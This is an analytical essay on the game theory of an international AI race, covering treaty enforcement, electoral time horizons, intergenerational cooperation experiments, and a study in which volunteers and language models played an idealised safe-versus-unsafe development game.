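| It builds alone (T) | (1 − p)W − pD | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Neither builds (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both build (P) | −pD | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Its rival builds alone (S) | −(1 − p)W − pD | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At p = 0.05, T > R > P > S, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 0.2, R is greater than T and the game is a stag hunt. Ash's threshold of one half is correct only if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

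The post correctly points out that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, because a country deciding whether to build alone isn't at risk of losing. But the fear of losing still affects how much trust an agreement needs. In the table's example with p = 0.2, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 44 per cent chance that its rival will too. If losing is worth −5 instead of −1, that chance must be at least 71 per cent.

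A stag hunt just above the threshold also requires a lot of trust. In this model, a country should hold back only if it believes the probability that its rival will do the same is at least (1 − p)W/(pD). With W = 1 and D = 9, that is 90 per cent when p is 0.11, but only 11 per cent when p is 0.5. So a government that thinks p is 0.11 is in a stag hunt, but may behave much as it would in a prisoner's dilemma.

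### Disagreement, smaller prizes and countries that want to race

The model uses a single p, but each leader acts on their own estimate, so one optimistic government is enough to start the race, however worried the other is. Suppose country A's leader puts p at 0.05 and country B's leader puts it at 0.2. A builds whatever B does. B would have preferred mutual restraint, but once it knows that A will build, its payoff is −1.8 if it builds and −2.6 if it holds back, so it builds too.

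What governments believe is hard to establish. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that two heads of AI companies, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. Their estimates don't show what the governments that would sign a treaty believe. The paper also mentions that Xi Jinping has spoken of losing control of AI, though its author is unsure what to make of this. Roussel and colleagues argue that official concern is growing, but most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and it includes a US order on sharing safety tests that the next president dropped. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

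Governments may also overestimate the benefit of winning the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would let one country dominate another. If AI advances through many levels, a country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The trailing country could also steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence.

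A smaller W lowers the threshold, which makes a stag hunt more likely. But this objection also weakens part of the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, because a system that can't overwhelm a rival's armed forces gives the rival less reason to attack and would probably do less damage if it escaped control. People who doubt that the system would give a decisive advantage should therefore reduce both W and D, and whether the threshold rises or falls depends on which is reduced further.

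W could also be larger than the example assumes. A reader commented on the LessWrong post that superintelligence might let an individual decision-maker live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The author doubted that government leaders were thinking this way yet. A leader who did might accept a risk that most citizens would refuse.

A country may prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. If both countries do, game theorists call the situation deadlock. Suppose, with W = 1, D = 9 and p = 0.05, that one country has an 80 per cent chance of winning if both build. It expects 0.95 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 0.45 = 0.12 from the race, compared with 0 from mutual restraint. Its rival expects −1.02 and would want a treaty, but has nothing to gain from holding back alone. At p = 0.2, the stronger country would expect −1.32 and would want a treaty too.

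President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, suggests he might see the game this way, although a slogan is weak evidence of what a government would accept in negotiations. They also argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American decision to race could provoke China into racing too.

A race between two countries wouldn't show which game they were playing. Both will race in a prisoner's dilemma, but they will also race in a stag hunt if they distrust each other. To tell the difference, one would have to know what each country would do if it were confident that the other had stopped.

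### What each game requires of a treaty

In a prisoner's dilemma, trust isn't enough, so a treaty needs enforcement that changes the payoffs. At p = 0.05 in the table, a country gains 0.5 by building alone. If other countries punished only half of all violations, each punishment would have to reduce the violator's payoff by more than 1 unit, the whole value of winning. A country that had already won might be able to ignore any punishment, so the others would need to act while it was still building.

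One proposal is to threaten sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missile strikes against any project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such deterrence could slow a race for a while but might lead to a nuclear war. If AI companies became good enough at resisting sabotage and hacking, only missiles would be left. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed the site housed a forbidden project.

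Rewards can also change the payoffs. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing as long as both countries prefer it to a race. Such a pact could suit the case Roussel and colleagues found, where the weaker country races even though the leader pauses. But the leader would be helping a rival, which would be hard to defend in an election campaign.

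In a stag hunt, a treaty mainly has to assure each country that the others will cooperate, which calls for verification more than punishment. Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect and still work, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. They expect the very large data centres needed for superintelligence to be visible from outside a country, and suggest adding whistleblowers, independent auditors and controls built into chips. They concede that verification would become harder if developers could train such systems with less computing power or spread the work over many sites.

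Inspectors can also find out too much. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Coe and Vaynman, who concluded that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes military secrets. Inspections may also encourage risk-taking, since teams in the 2013 model take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. Ideally, an inspection would confirm that a country has stopped without revealing how far it had got.

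A treaty that covers only some developers will achieve much less in either game than one that covers them all. When one company in Gan's model slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the danger falls much less than it would under a common rule.

Verification is useful whichever game governments are playing, because nobody can punish a violation without detecting it. Governments could start work on inspections before they agree about p. But inspections alone would not hold back a government that thought p was 0.05. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress a shared understanding of the risks as well as verification.

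A country's view of the risks can also change when its government does. Suppose a president who puts p at 0.2 signs a treaty that relies on inspections, and loses the next election to someone who puts it at 0.05. The new president would have a reason to break a treaty that would have been stable under the first. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each nation as a single rational actor, whereas an American governing party is also trying to win an election every four years.

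## How short terms in office affect cooperation between nations

In most models of the AI race, each country chooses only once, but a government that has signed a treaty must keep deciding whether to honour it. Fear of retaliation encourages it to comply, and a leader who may soon lose office has less to fear. This is the simplest argument that short time horizons make the race worse. However, elections can make cooperation easier, and in some kinds of race a patient leader is more dangerous than an impatient one.

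### How patient a leader has to be

Suppose two countries play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs as before (T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1). Each country uses a strategy called a grim trigger, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. Let δ be the discount factor.

A country that always cooperates gets R in every round:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

A country that defects gets T once, and P in every round after that:

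T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5.

Suppose each round of the prisoner's dilemma lasts one term of office, and a leader values results in the next term at 0.9 times the same results in this one, but only if still in power. The leader's effective discount factor is then 0.9 multiplied by the chance of re-election.

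| | Re-election chance 0.5 | Re-election chance 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective discount factor | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Value of cooperating | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| Value of defecting | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Best choice | Defect | Cooperate |

Both leaders need a re-election chance of at least 0.56 to keep the agreement, because a leader who expects the other to defect will defect too. Even a president for life therefore can't sustain a treaty with a prime minister who is likely to lose the next election.

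Inspections can make up for a good deal of electoral insecurity. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives a similar condition in which the length of a round is the time it takes to detect a breach and respond. If inspectors would catch a cheat within six months instead of four years, the leader with an even chance of re-election would have an effective discount factor of about 0.9 per round, well above the threshold. (This assumes that the government could fall at any point in its term.)

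### Voters who punish a breach

In the example, keeping the agreement does not affect the leader's chance of re-election. Conconi and Sahuguet (2009) found that the need to win re-election can make cooperation easier. Two leaders who face re-election may be able to sustain an agreement that two leaders who stayed in power forever could not.

Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2017), in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace*, show how this works in a model of war. Their leaders care about the country's payoffs even after leaving office, and they also value each term in power at Z. A leader whom nobody can remove faces the usual threshold of (T − R)/(T − P). If voters always re-elect a leader who cooperates and always dismiss one who defects, the threshold falls to

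(T − R)/(T − P + Z)

With Z = 4, it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because a leader who breaks the agreement loses office as well as the benefits of cooperation.

A leader in their last permitted term has no election to lose, so the threshold goes back up to 0.5. In an earlier study of 177 countries since 1816, the same three economists found that democracies fought each other less than other pairs of countries did, except when a term limit barred at least one of the leaders from standing again. They built the model to explain this pattern, so the pattern is not an independent test of it.

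The result depends on voters wanting their leader to cooperate. That is plausible for war, in which voters may die, but voters might see breaking an AI agreement as a national success. Suppose a leader has a discount factor of 0.6, values each term at 4, and has a 0.7 chance of re-election after breaking the agreement but a 0.5 chance after keeping it. In the model of Conconi and colleagues, this leader breaks the agreement, although an unelected leader with the same discount factor would keep it.

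Conconi and Sahuguet found that if voters give too much weight to recent events, leaders may "collude" to win re-election, in which case term limits may help cooperation. For instance, if two presidents face election in different years, each might overlook a popular breach of their agreement that the other commits just before an election.

### Promises a leader cannot keep

A leader who intends to honour an agreement may still fail to deliver it. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes negotiation as a two-level game in which leaders bargain with each other and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at home. A country's "win-set", in his terms, is the set of agreements that would win enough domestic support. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

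Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it can't get the agreement approved at home. The threat of retaliation deters only voluntary defection. A successor who cancels a treaty poses a similar problem for the other country, because punishing the new leader doesn't change what the old one could promise.

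A small win-set makes negotiations more likely to fail, but it can also help a negotiator win concessions. When President Carter was negotiating the Panama Canal treaty, he warned the Panamanian leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions could cost him the Senate's approval. An American president could give China the same warning about an AI treaty, which would need the votes of two thirds of the Senate. But China would then have reason to doubt that the president could get any treaty approved.

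At the Bonn summit of 1978, elected leaders made difficult promises and kept nearly all of them. West Germany agreed to a stimulus worth 1 per cent of national income, Japan promised new efforts to grow faster, and Carter promised to remove controls on American oil prices. West Germany and Japan acted more than six months before Carter did. He could then have broken his promise, but in April 1979 he decided to lift the controls gradually, with the last step after the 1980 election.

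Putnam credits the success of the Bonn agreement to factions in each government that already wanted the policy and used foreign pressure to win the argument at home. The Bonn governments were allies negotiating economic policy, so the case provides little evidence about whether rivals would trust each other in the same way over AI. It does suggest that a treaty is more likely to last if officials in each country want its safeguards for domestic reasons.

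### Treaties designed to win elections

Elections can also affect what governments put in an agreement. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018), in *Reelection and Renegotiation*, model a government that negotiates with a foreign government and then faces an election. Whoever wins can try to renegotiate, as Britain's Labour government did in 1974 over the terms on which its Conservative predecessor had joined the European Economic Community.

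In the model, a government hostile to the agreement can get more from the foreign government because its threat to leave is believable, but it may leave when voters would rather stay. If the existing terms are generous, voters prefer a friendlier government that will protect those terms. The foreign government therefore has a reason to offer a friendly incumbent good terms shortly before an election. The two governments may even sign an agreement whose immediate costs exceed its benefits.

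A hostile incumbent has the opposite incentive, since a good agreement would help its friendlier opponent. Buisseret and Bernhardt find that such a government will refuse even a mutually beneficial deal if the election is too close. When the agreement can't affect the election, expectations about who will win don't affect whether the two governments sign. Turnover alone does not prevent agreement in this model. However, the project being negotiated pays off in the same period that a government carries it out, and many AI safeguards would take longer to pay off.

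Battaglini and Harstad (2020), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, explain why governments sign treaties that they or their successors may not honour. They have environmental treaties in mind, so their model has a green party and a brown party. Suppose that complying with a treaty means a loss of 2 for the green party, 4 for the median voter and 6 for the brown party, each judged by their own preferences. A party complies if the sanction for breaking the treaty is large enough.

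| Sanction | Which party would comply | Party the treaty helps |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Neither | Neither |
| 2 | Green only | Brown, because the median voter would rather pay 2 than 4 |
| 6 | Green only | Green, because the median voter would rather pay 4 than 6 |
| Above 6 | Both | Neither |

If the sanction were above 6, both parties would comply with the treaty, so the incumbent would gain no votes from it. If holding office is valuable enough, a green incumbent chooses a sanction of 6 and a brown incumbent chooses 2. Either way, compliance depends on who wins the election. Battaglini and Harstad show that such a treaty is never the best one for the two countries together. Incumbents also promise larger pollution cuts than they otherwise would, to compensate for the chance that the cuts won't happen.

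An AI treaty with ambitious targets and mild penalties could have the same origin, but modellers disagree about whether electoral pressure leads to ambitious targets. Spycher (2024) finds in *Elections and Political Polarisation* that it often makes a green incumbent moderate its aims.

Short horizons might even make treaties more popular with governments. A leader may want to delay making sacrifices but hope that future governments will behave responsibly, and a treaty can bind those governments. *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler) finds that this kind of time inconsistency increases the number of countries that sign, especially when politics is unstable and polarised. The effect is stronger when countries do each other little harm across borders, so it is less likely to apply to the gravest risks from AI.

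### Why patient governments may take longer to agree

Governments have many possible treaties to choose from and each prefers a different one, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that they know what they would be agreeing to. Fearon argues that patience makes a treaty easier to enforce but harder to negotiate, because each side has more to gain by holding out for better terms.

His model has two stages. The countries first bargain over two possible agreements, and each waits for the other to give in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the terms they have chosen. Let x be what one country gets each year from the agreement it prefers, and y what it gets from the other agreement. Its rival gets 1 − x or 1 − y. Having no agreement costs the two countries c₁ and c₂ a year, and r is the yearly rate at which both discount the future. If neither gives in immediately, the average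 wait is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

The wait gets longer as r gets smaller. In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0 and each country loses 5 a year without an agreement, so the average wait is 1/(10r) years. The table adds the assumption that a cheating country gains 5 a year until the other side responds.

| Yearly discount rate | Longest detection time at which the treaty still holds | Average wait for a treaty |
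|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 years | 2.4 months |
| 10% | 6.9 years | 1 year |
| 2% | 35 years | 5 years |

The patient countries in the bottom row could enforce almost any treaty, but they would wait much longer to get one. They value better terms more because they count the benefits over more years, and they lose relatively little by waiting another year.

Fearon finds this pattern in the early Cold War. The superpowers expected to deal with each other for a long time, which should have helped them cooperate. Yet in 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued against giving up the American advantage in an arms race that the Soviet economy could not sustain indefinitely. He thought holding out would bring better terms. Deadlines, by contrast, can push governments to agree. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American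 negotiators' authority from Congress ran out.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Fearon acknowledges that leaders' patience is hard to measure and that he could make only broad comparisons. His model also allows only two possible agreements. If negotiators can propose compromises, bargaining theory does not establish whether patience causes delay.

In his argument, short terms can also prevent a treaty before bargaining starts, because impatient governments that expect an agreement to collapse have no reason to negotiate seriously. For AI, though, a five-year wait could be nearly as bad as no treaty. Fear of an accident would shorten the wait, because both sides give in sooner when going without an agreement does them more harm. In the example, doubling that harm for both countries halves the wait, but they would both have to believe in the danger.

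### Generations that cannot retaliate

Neglecting the future can look like a prisoner's dilemma played over time. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner compares the two in his work on climate change, including *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006). In his "pure intergenerational problem," generations never overlap, and each can benefit itself at the expense of those that follow.

Suppose that a generation loses 1 unit by holding back, but spares the next generation a loss of 3. If every generation holds back, each one after the first is better off by 2 than if none does. But whatever the others do, each generation is better off by 1 if it doesn't hold back. As in the prisoner's dilemma, when all act in their own interest, almost all of them (here, every generation but the first) end up worse off than if they had all held back.

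The exception is the first generation, which would have to start by giving up 1 and would get nothing in return. It therefore has no reason to look for an agreement, unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Later generations also can't reciprocate or punish. A country that breaks a treaty may suffer for it in the next round, but by the time a later generation discovers what an earlier one did, the people responsible are dead. Even a generation that is patient about its own future therefore has no selfish reason to hold back, and would do so only if it cared about its successors for their own sake.

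Successive governments in one country are in a better position, because living voters can punish a party for the damage it left behind. But if the harm comes only after today's voters have died, a treaty might not help. Two governments that neglect the distant future could agree on terms that suit them but harm future people, who have no part in the negotiations.

### When one victory ends the game

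Retaliation also fails if breaking the agreement once can settle the race. Fearon gives the example of factions that agree to share power after a civil war. If one of them seizes the state, the others may be too weak to respond.

The discount-factor condition can include this risk. Let w be the chance that a country which breaks the agreement gains a permanent lead before its rival can respond. Suppose that a country with such a lead gets T in every later round. Cooperation then requires

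δ(1 − w) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the usual payoffs, the leader with an effective discount factor of 0.63 keeps the agreement only if w is below about 0.21. If w is above 0.5, no leader, however patient, will keep it.

A longer horizon then increases the temptation to break the agreement. At w = 0.8, a leader with a discount factor of 0.45 gains about 3 by breaking it, while one with a discount factor of 0.9 gains about 13, because the patient leader puts more weight on the years after victory. So if governments believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others for good, giving leaders longer terms could speed up the race, contrary to the linking claim.

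### Agreements in small steps

Governments may be able to restore the later rounds by dividing an agreement into steps small enough that no single breach would be decisive. For example, two countries could each shut down a tenth of their largest AI data centres and continue only after inspectors confirm that both have done so. A country that cheated would gain an advantage for one step but lose the benefits of all the remaining steps.

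Suppose a country that cheated for a whole four-year term would have a 60 per cent chance of gaining a permanent lead, but inspections every six months would cut this to 6 per cent. For the leader with a 0.7 chance of re-election, the left side of the condition without inspections is 0.63 × 0.4 = 0.25, which is below 0.5, so the agreement fails. With inspections, the discount factor for each six-month round is about 0.94, so the left side is 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.88 and the agreement holds.

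Small steps should also make bargaining easier. In Fearon's model, countries hold out for less time when the possible agreements differ little. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is an example of a partial agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union had spent six years discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, but could not agree on inspections inside Soviet territory. They then agreed to stop the tests that each could detect from outside, such as those in the atmosphere. If one side resumed testing, the other could do the same.

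The treaty left both countries free to test underground, and the arms race continued. An AI agreement could likewise begin with whatever is easiest to check and never reach the systems that matter most. Each new step might also need approval at home, which creates more chances for opponents or an election to stop the process.

If both countries know that cooperation will end on a certain date, neither risks losing future cooperation by cheating in the final round. Expecting this, they may cheat in the round before, and so on back to the start. Governments can avoid the problem by continuing inspections and shared benefits with no fixed end date.

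Rapid progress in AI makes it harder to keep the steps small. A six-month head start that would be harmless while AI systems improve slowly could be decisive if they began to improve themselves. If six months of cheating offered a better than even chance of a permanent lead, the two countries in this example would have to inspect each other more than twice a year.

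## Experiments on cooperation, voting and the future

In experiments, most people will make a small sacrifice for strangers who can't repay them, even though a selfish generation has no reason to make sacrifices for later ones. They often still fail to protect the future, because a few others take too much or because they expect others to take too much.

### Voting on what to leave behind

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) introduced the intergenerational goods game. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next group of five. If they take more, it stays empty and every later group gets nothing. After each group, there is an 80 per cent chance that another will follow.

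The players were Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They received 50 cents for taking part and could earn up to $1 more, so a player who took a fair share of 10 units instead of 20 gave up about 50 cents for the sake of strangers.

When each player decided alone, 68 per cent took 10 units or fewer, but only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second group were still full, and none lasted to the fourth. In another version, the players voted and each received the median of the five votes. All 20 pools survived until the game ended.

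Part of the reason is the way a median vote deals with extremes. Suppose each player has a 68 per cent chance of wanting 10 units and otherwise wants 20. Without a vote, one greedy player is enough to empty the pool, so it survives only if all five hold back:

0.68⁵ ≈ 0.15

With a vote, three restrained players can overrule two greedy ones. The chance of having at least three is

10(0.68³)(0.32²) + 5(0.68⁴)(0.32) + 0.68⁵ ≈ 0.81

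Voting also changed what people wanted. The share who chose 10 units or fewer rose to 88 per cent, which would raise the chance of survival to 0.99. Hauser and colleagues think that many people will hold back only if others do too, and that a binding vote reassures them that nobody can take advantage of their restraint.

Voting can't replace concern for the future, though. In a dilemma within one group, even selfish players would vote for restraint that bound everyone, because they would share the benefits. In this game, all the benefits go to later groups, so a selfish majority would vote to empty the pool.

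The amount players had to give up affected a pool's survival more than the odds that another group would benefit. When the chance of another group fell by 10 percentage points, a pool was about 5 points less likely to survive. Lowering the safe limit by 10 units, which required players to give up more, reduced the chance of survival by about 15 points. If voters feel the same way about AI, reducing the sacrifice a safeguard requires could increase support for it more than proving that future generations will exist to benefit from it.

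In a further version, only three of the five players had to follow the vote, and the other two took what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' choices to simulate much longer games, in which 84 per cent of pools survived after 15 groups under full voting but only 1.5 per cent under partial voting. They compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that did not bind every country. A national vote to hold back on AI would have the same weakness, since it wouldn't bind rival countries.

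Players in the original game knew exactly how much they could safely take, but nobody knows how much caution AI requires. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) ran a version with 415 online players and a safe limit of 40 units in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*. Some players knew the limit, and others knew only that it was between 30 and 50.

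| Share of pools refilled by each group | Limit known | Limit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Without a vote | 16.7% | 23.1% |
| With a vote | 87.5% | 84.6% |

Voting helped a great deal in both cases. The small differences between the columns mean little, because each of the four versions started with only ten pools.

Balmford and colleagues also separated the two ways in which voting helps, which are overruling greedy players and leading people to choose differently. They took the choices of people who had not voted and calculated what would have happened under a median vote. In their simulations with a known limit, this raised the share of pools refilled from 19 to 33 per cent, while real voting raised it to 90 per cent, so most of the improvement came from people choosing differently. With an uncertain limit, applying a median vote raised the share from 8 to 56 per cent and real voting raised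 it to 78 per cent, so most of the improvement came from overruling greedy players.

Hauser and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Among 128 countries, the more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies, after allowing for differences in income, inequality and corruption. But democracies differ from other countries in many ways, so this doesn't show that voting made their policies more sustainable.

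### Elected delegates

Citizens rarely vote directly on how much to sacrifice. They elect people who decide for them, and experiments on elected delegates are less encouraging.

*Delegation in the provision of global public goods* (2014) describes an experiment in which delegates who faced re-election decided how much their group's members would contribute to something that benefited every group. Delegates asked everyone in their group to pay the same amount, although standard theory predicted that they would exploit their own members. But some groups contributed more than others, and cooperation fell over time. The outcome was almost 50 per cent less efficient than the experiment's benchmark.

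The delegates were fair to the people who could vote them out, but this did not produce cooperation between groups. Their situation is closer to that of governments in an AI race than a direct vote within a single group is. Balmford and colleagues also cite a 2016 experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which decisions by elected representatives led to less cooperation.

### Deciding alone or with others

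Players may empty a pool because they don't care about later groups or because they don't trust the people they are playing with. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026), in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, tried to separate these two explanations. Visitors to a science festival in Montpellier played a game of five generations, with a pool of 60 units and a safe limit of 30. Some players decided alone for their whole generation, while others shared the decision with two people they could not talk to. In both versions, a player who took a fair share instead of the maximum stood to lose €4.50.

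In the first generation, 97.8 per cent of people deciding alone held back, compared with 69.9 per cent of those in groups of three. Bayle and colleagues estimate from these rates that the pool would last 4.7 generations with one decision-maker and 1.7 with three. The pool lasted longer in simulations that used the exact amounts people took, because some players took much less than their share, which offset others who took more than theirs.

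Bayle and colleagues believe that players in groups of three were pessimistic about each other, but they didn't ask players what they expected. Visitors to a science festival may care more about the environment than most people. That could explain why so many players held back, but not why those deciding alone did so more often, since players were randomly assigned to each version. The figures come from 260 of the 371 participants.

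If governments behave the same way, each could care about the future and still neglect it because it doubts that the others will cooperate. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, found that groups rarely contributed enough for later generations without punishment, and did somewhat better when members could punish each other.

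### Someone to speak for the future

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues propose a different remedy, which they call Future Design. Some of the people making a decision imagine that they belong to a future generation and argue on its behalf.

In *Negotiating with the future* (2017), Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues tested whether students would choose more sustainably if one of them represented future generations. Groups of three chose between an option that paid them more and one that left more for later groups. Some groups included an "imaginary future person", a member assigned to represent later generations, as *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* explains. These groups chose the sustainable option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the others.

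A student may feel obliged to play the part an experimenter has assigned, and it is hard to know how long the effect would last outside a laboratory. The town of Yahaba in northern Japan provides some evidence from real planning. Residents formed four groups to discuss the town's future. Two groups spoke as present-day residents, and two imagined they were living in 2060. The groups then negotiated a common list of proposals. Hara and colleagues reported in 2019 that more than half of the agreed proposals came from the groups that had imagined living in 2060.

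Four groups in one town are too few to show that the method works in general. Residents discussing their own town also have no rival that might gain if they are cautious. In an AI race, someone speaking for the citizens of 2060 could argue for restraint, but could also argue that those citizens would suffer if a hostile country won.

### Impatience and distrust

Voters may reject a policy investment because they want benefits sooner or because they doubt the benefits will ever come. Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews ran survey experiments to separate these reasons. In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), they varied how long people would have to wait for a policy's benefits. Support was lower when the wait was longer, mainly because people were uncertain whether the policy would work over such a long period and whether later politicians would stick to it. Jacobs and Matthews found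 little evidence of impatience as such. Even a patient voter who thinks that each of the next three governments has a 30 per cent chance of cancelling a programme will give its later benefits only about a third of their full weight (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

In *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2017), Jacobs and Matthews found that support for public investment depended partly on whether institutional rules gave people reason to expect the government to deliver. A commitment device could therefore make a policy more popular as well as harder to cancel. Voters might more readily accept the cost of testing frontier models if they believed the next government could not quietly close the testing agency.

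Christensen and Rapeli (2021), in *Immediate Rewards or Delayed Gratification?*, used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between imaginary policies that differ in several ways at once, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. They found no strong general preference among Finns for policies whose benefits came sooner. Finns have high trust in government, so this is what one would expect if distrust is a larger obstacle to long-term policies than impatience. But respondents did not have to pay for the policies they chose, and they might be less patient about a real tax.

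### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of online volunteers to play rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the average length was nine rounds.

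The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Players also earned points in every round:

| Points for one player | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A player earns more by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does, just as a player does by defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike in that game, two players who both choose Unsafe also earn more than two who both choose Safe, so they have no reason to choose Safe in a single round.

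At the end of the race, the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. Each Unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent in different versions of the game. When the maximum was 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 20 per cent chance of a setback. Tied players faced the same risk, but a player who lost the race always kept its points.

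The next table shows what a player could expect from a nine-round race if both players stuck to one choice throughout.

| Expected points for one player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| It alone always chooses Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Its rival alone always chooses Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

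With a maximum risk of 60 or 90 per cent, this would be a stag hunt, because each player does best by choosing Safe if the other does. But players could change their choice every round, and the smallest lead was enough to win. A player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds, against a rival who never did, would take the whole prize. Even in the most dangerous version, that player would face only a 10 per cent chance of a setback and could expect about 99 points instead of 59. Players therefore still had a strong incentive to be slightly less careful than their rivals, despite the heavy penalty for recklessness.

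Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment. Players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that they would be more careful at the higher risk. A separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

Players chose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time, when the maximum risk was 10 per cent. However, Fernández Domingos and Han added this version later, and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 34 per cent in the other two versions. The difference in how often players chose Unsafe was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics.

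A rival's last move predicted a player's next choice much better. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were roughly level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 80 to 90 per cent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This suggests that proof of a rival's caution could make people more cautious, as it would in a stag hunt.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it after their original predictions failed. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and their rival had chosen Safe, the effect, if anything, went the other way.

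The finding fits the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams that know they are weak take more risks. But every version of the experiment included a rival, so it can't show how much more careful people would have been without one. The setback also harmed only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm the loser and people who never took part in the race.

### Language models in the same race

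In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, play the same game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 per cent, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 per cent. The human average was 56 per cent.

GPT-5.4-nano came close to that average, at 54 per cent, but people responded mainly to their rival's last move, which had little influence on the model. People also differed from one another far more than separate runs of any one model did. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent, whereas people's choices changed much less.

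The models were very sensitive to instructions. Pham and colleagues told some of them that they were playing an executive with a particular attitude to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. When they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, the model's behaviour depended partly on which letter meant Safe.

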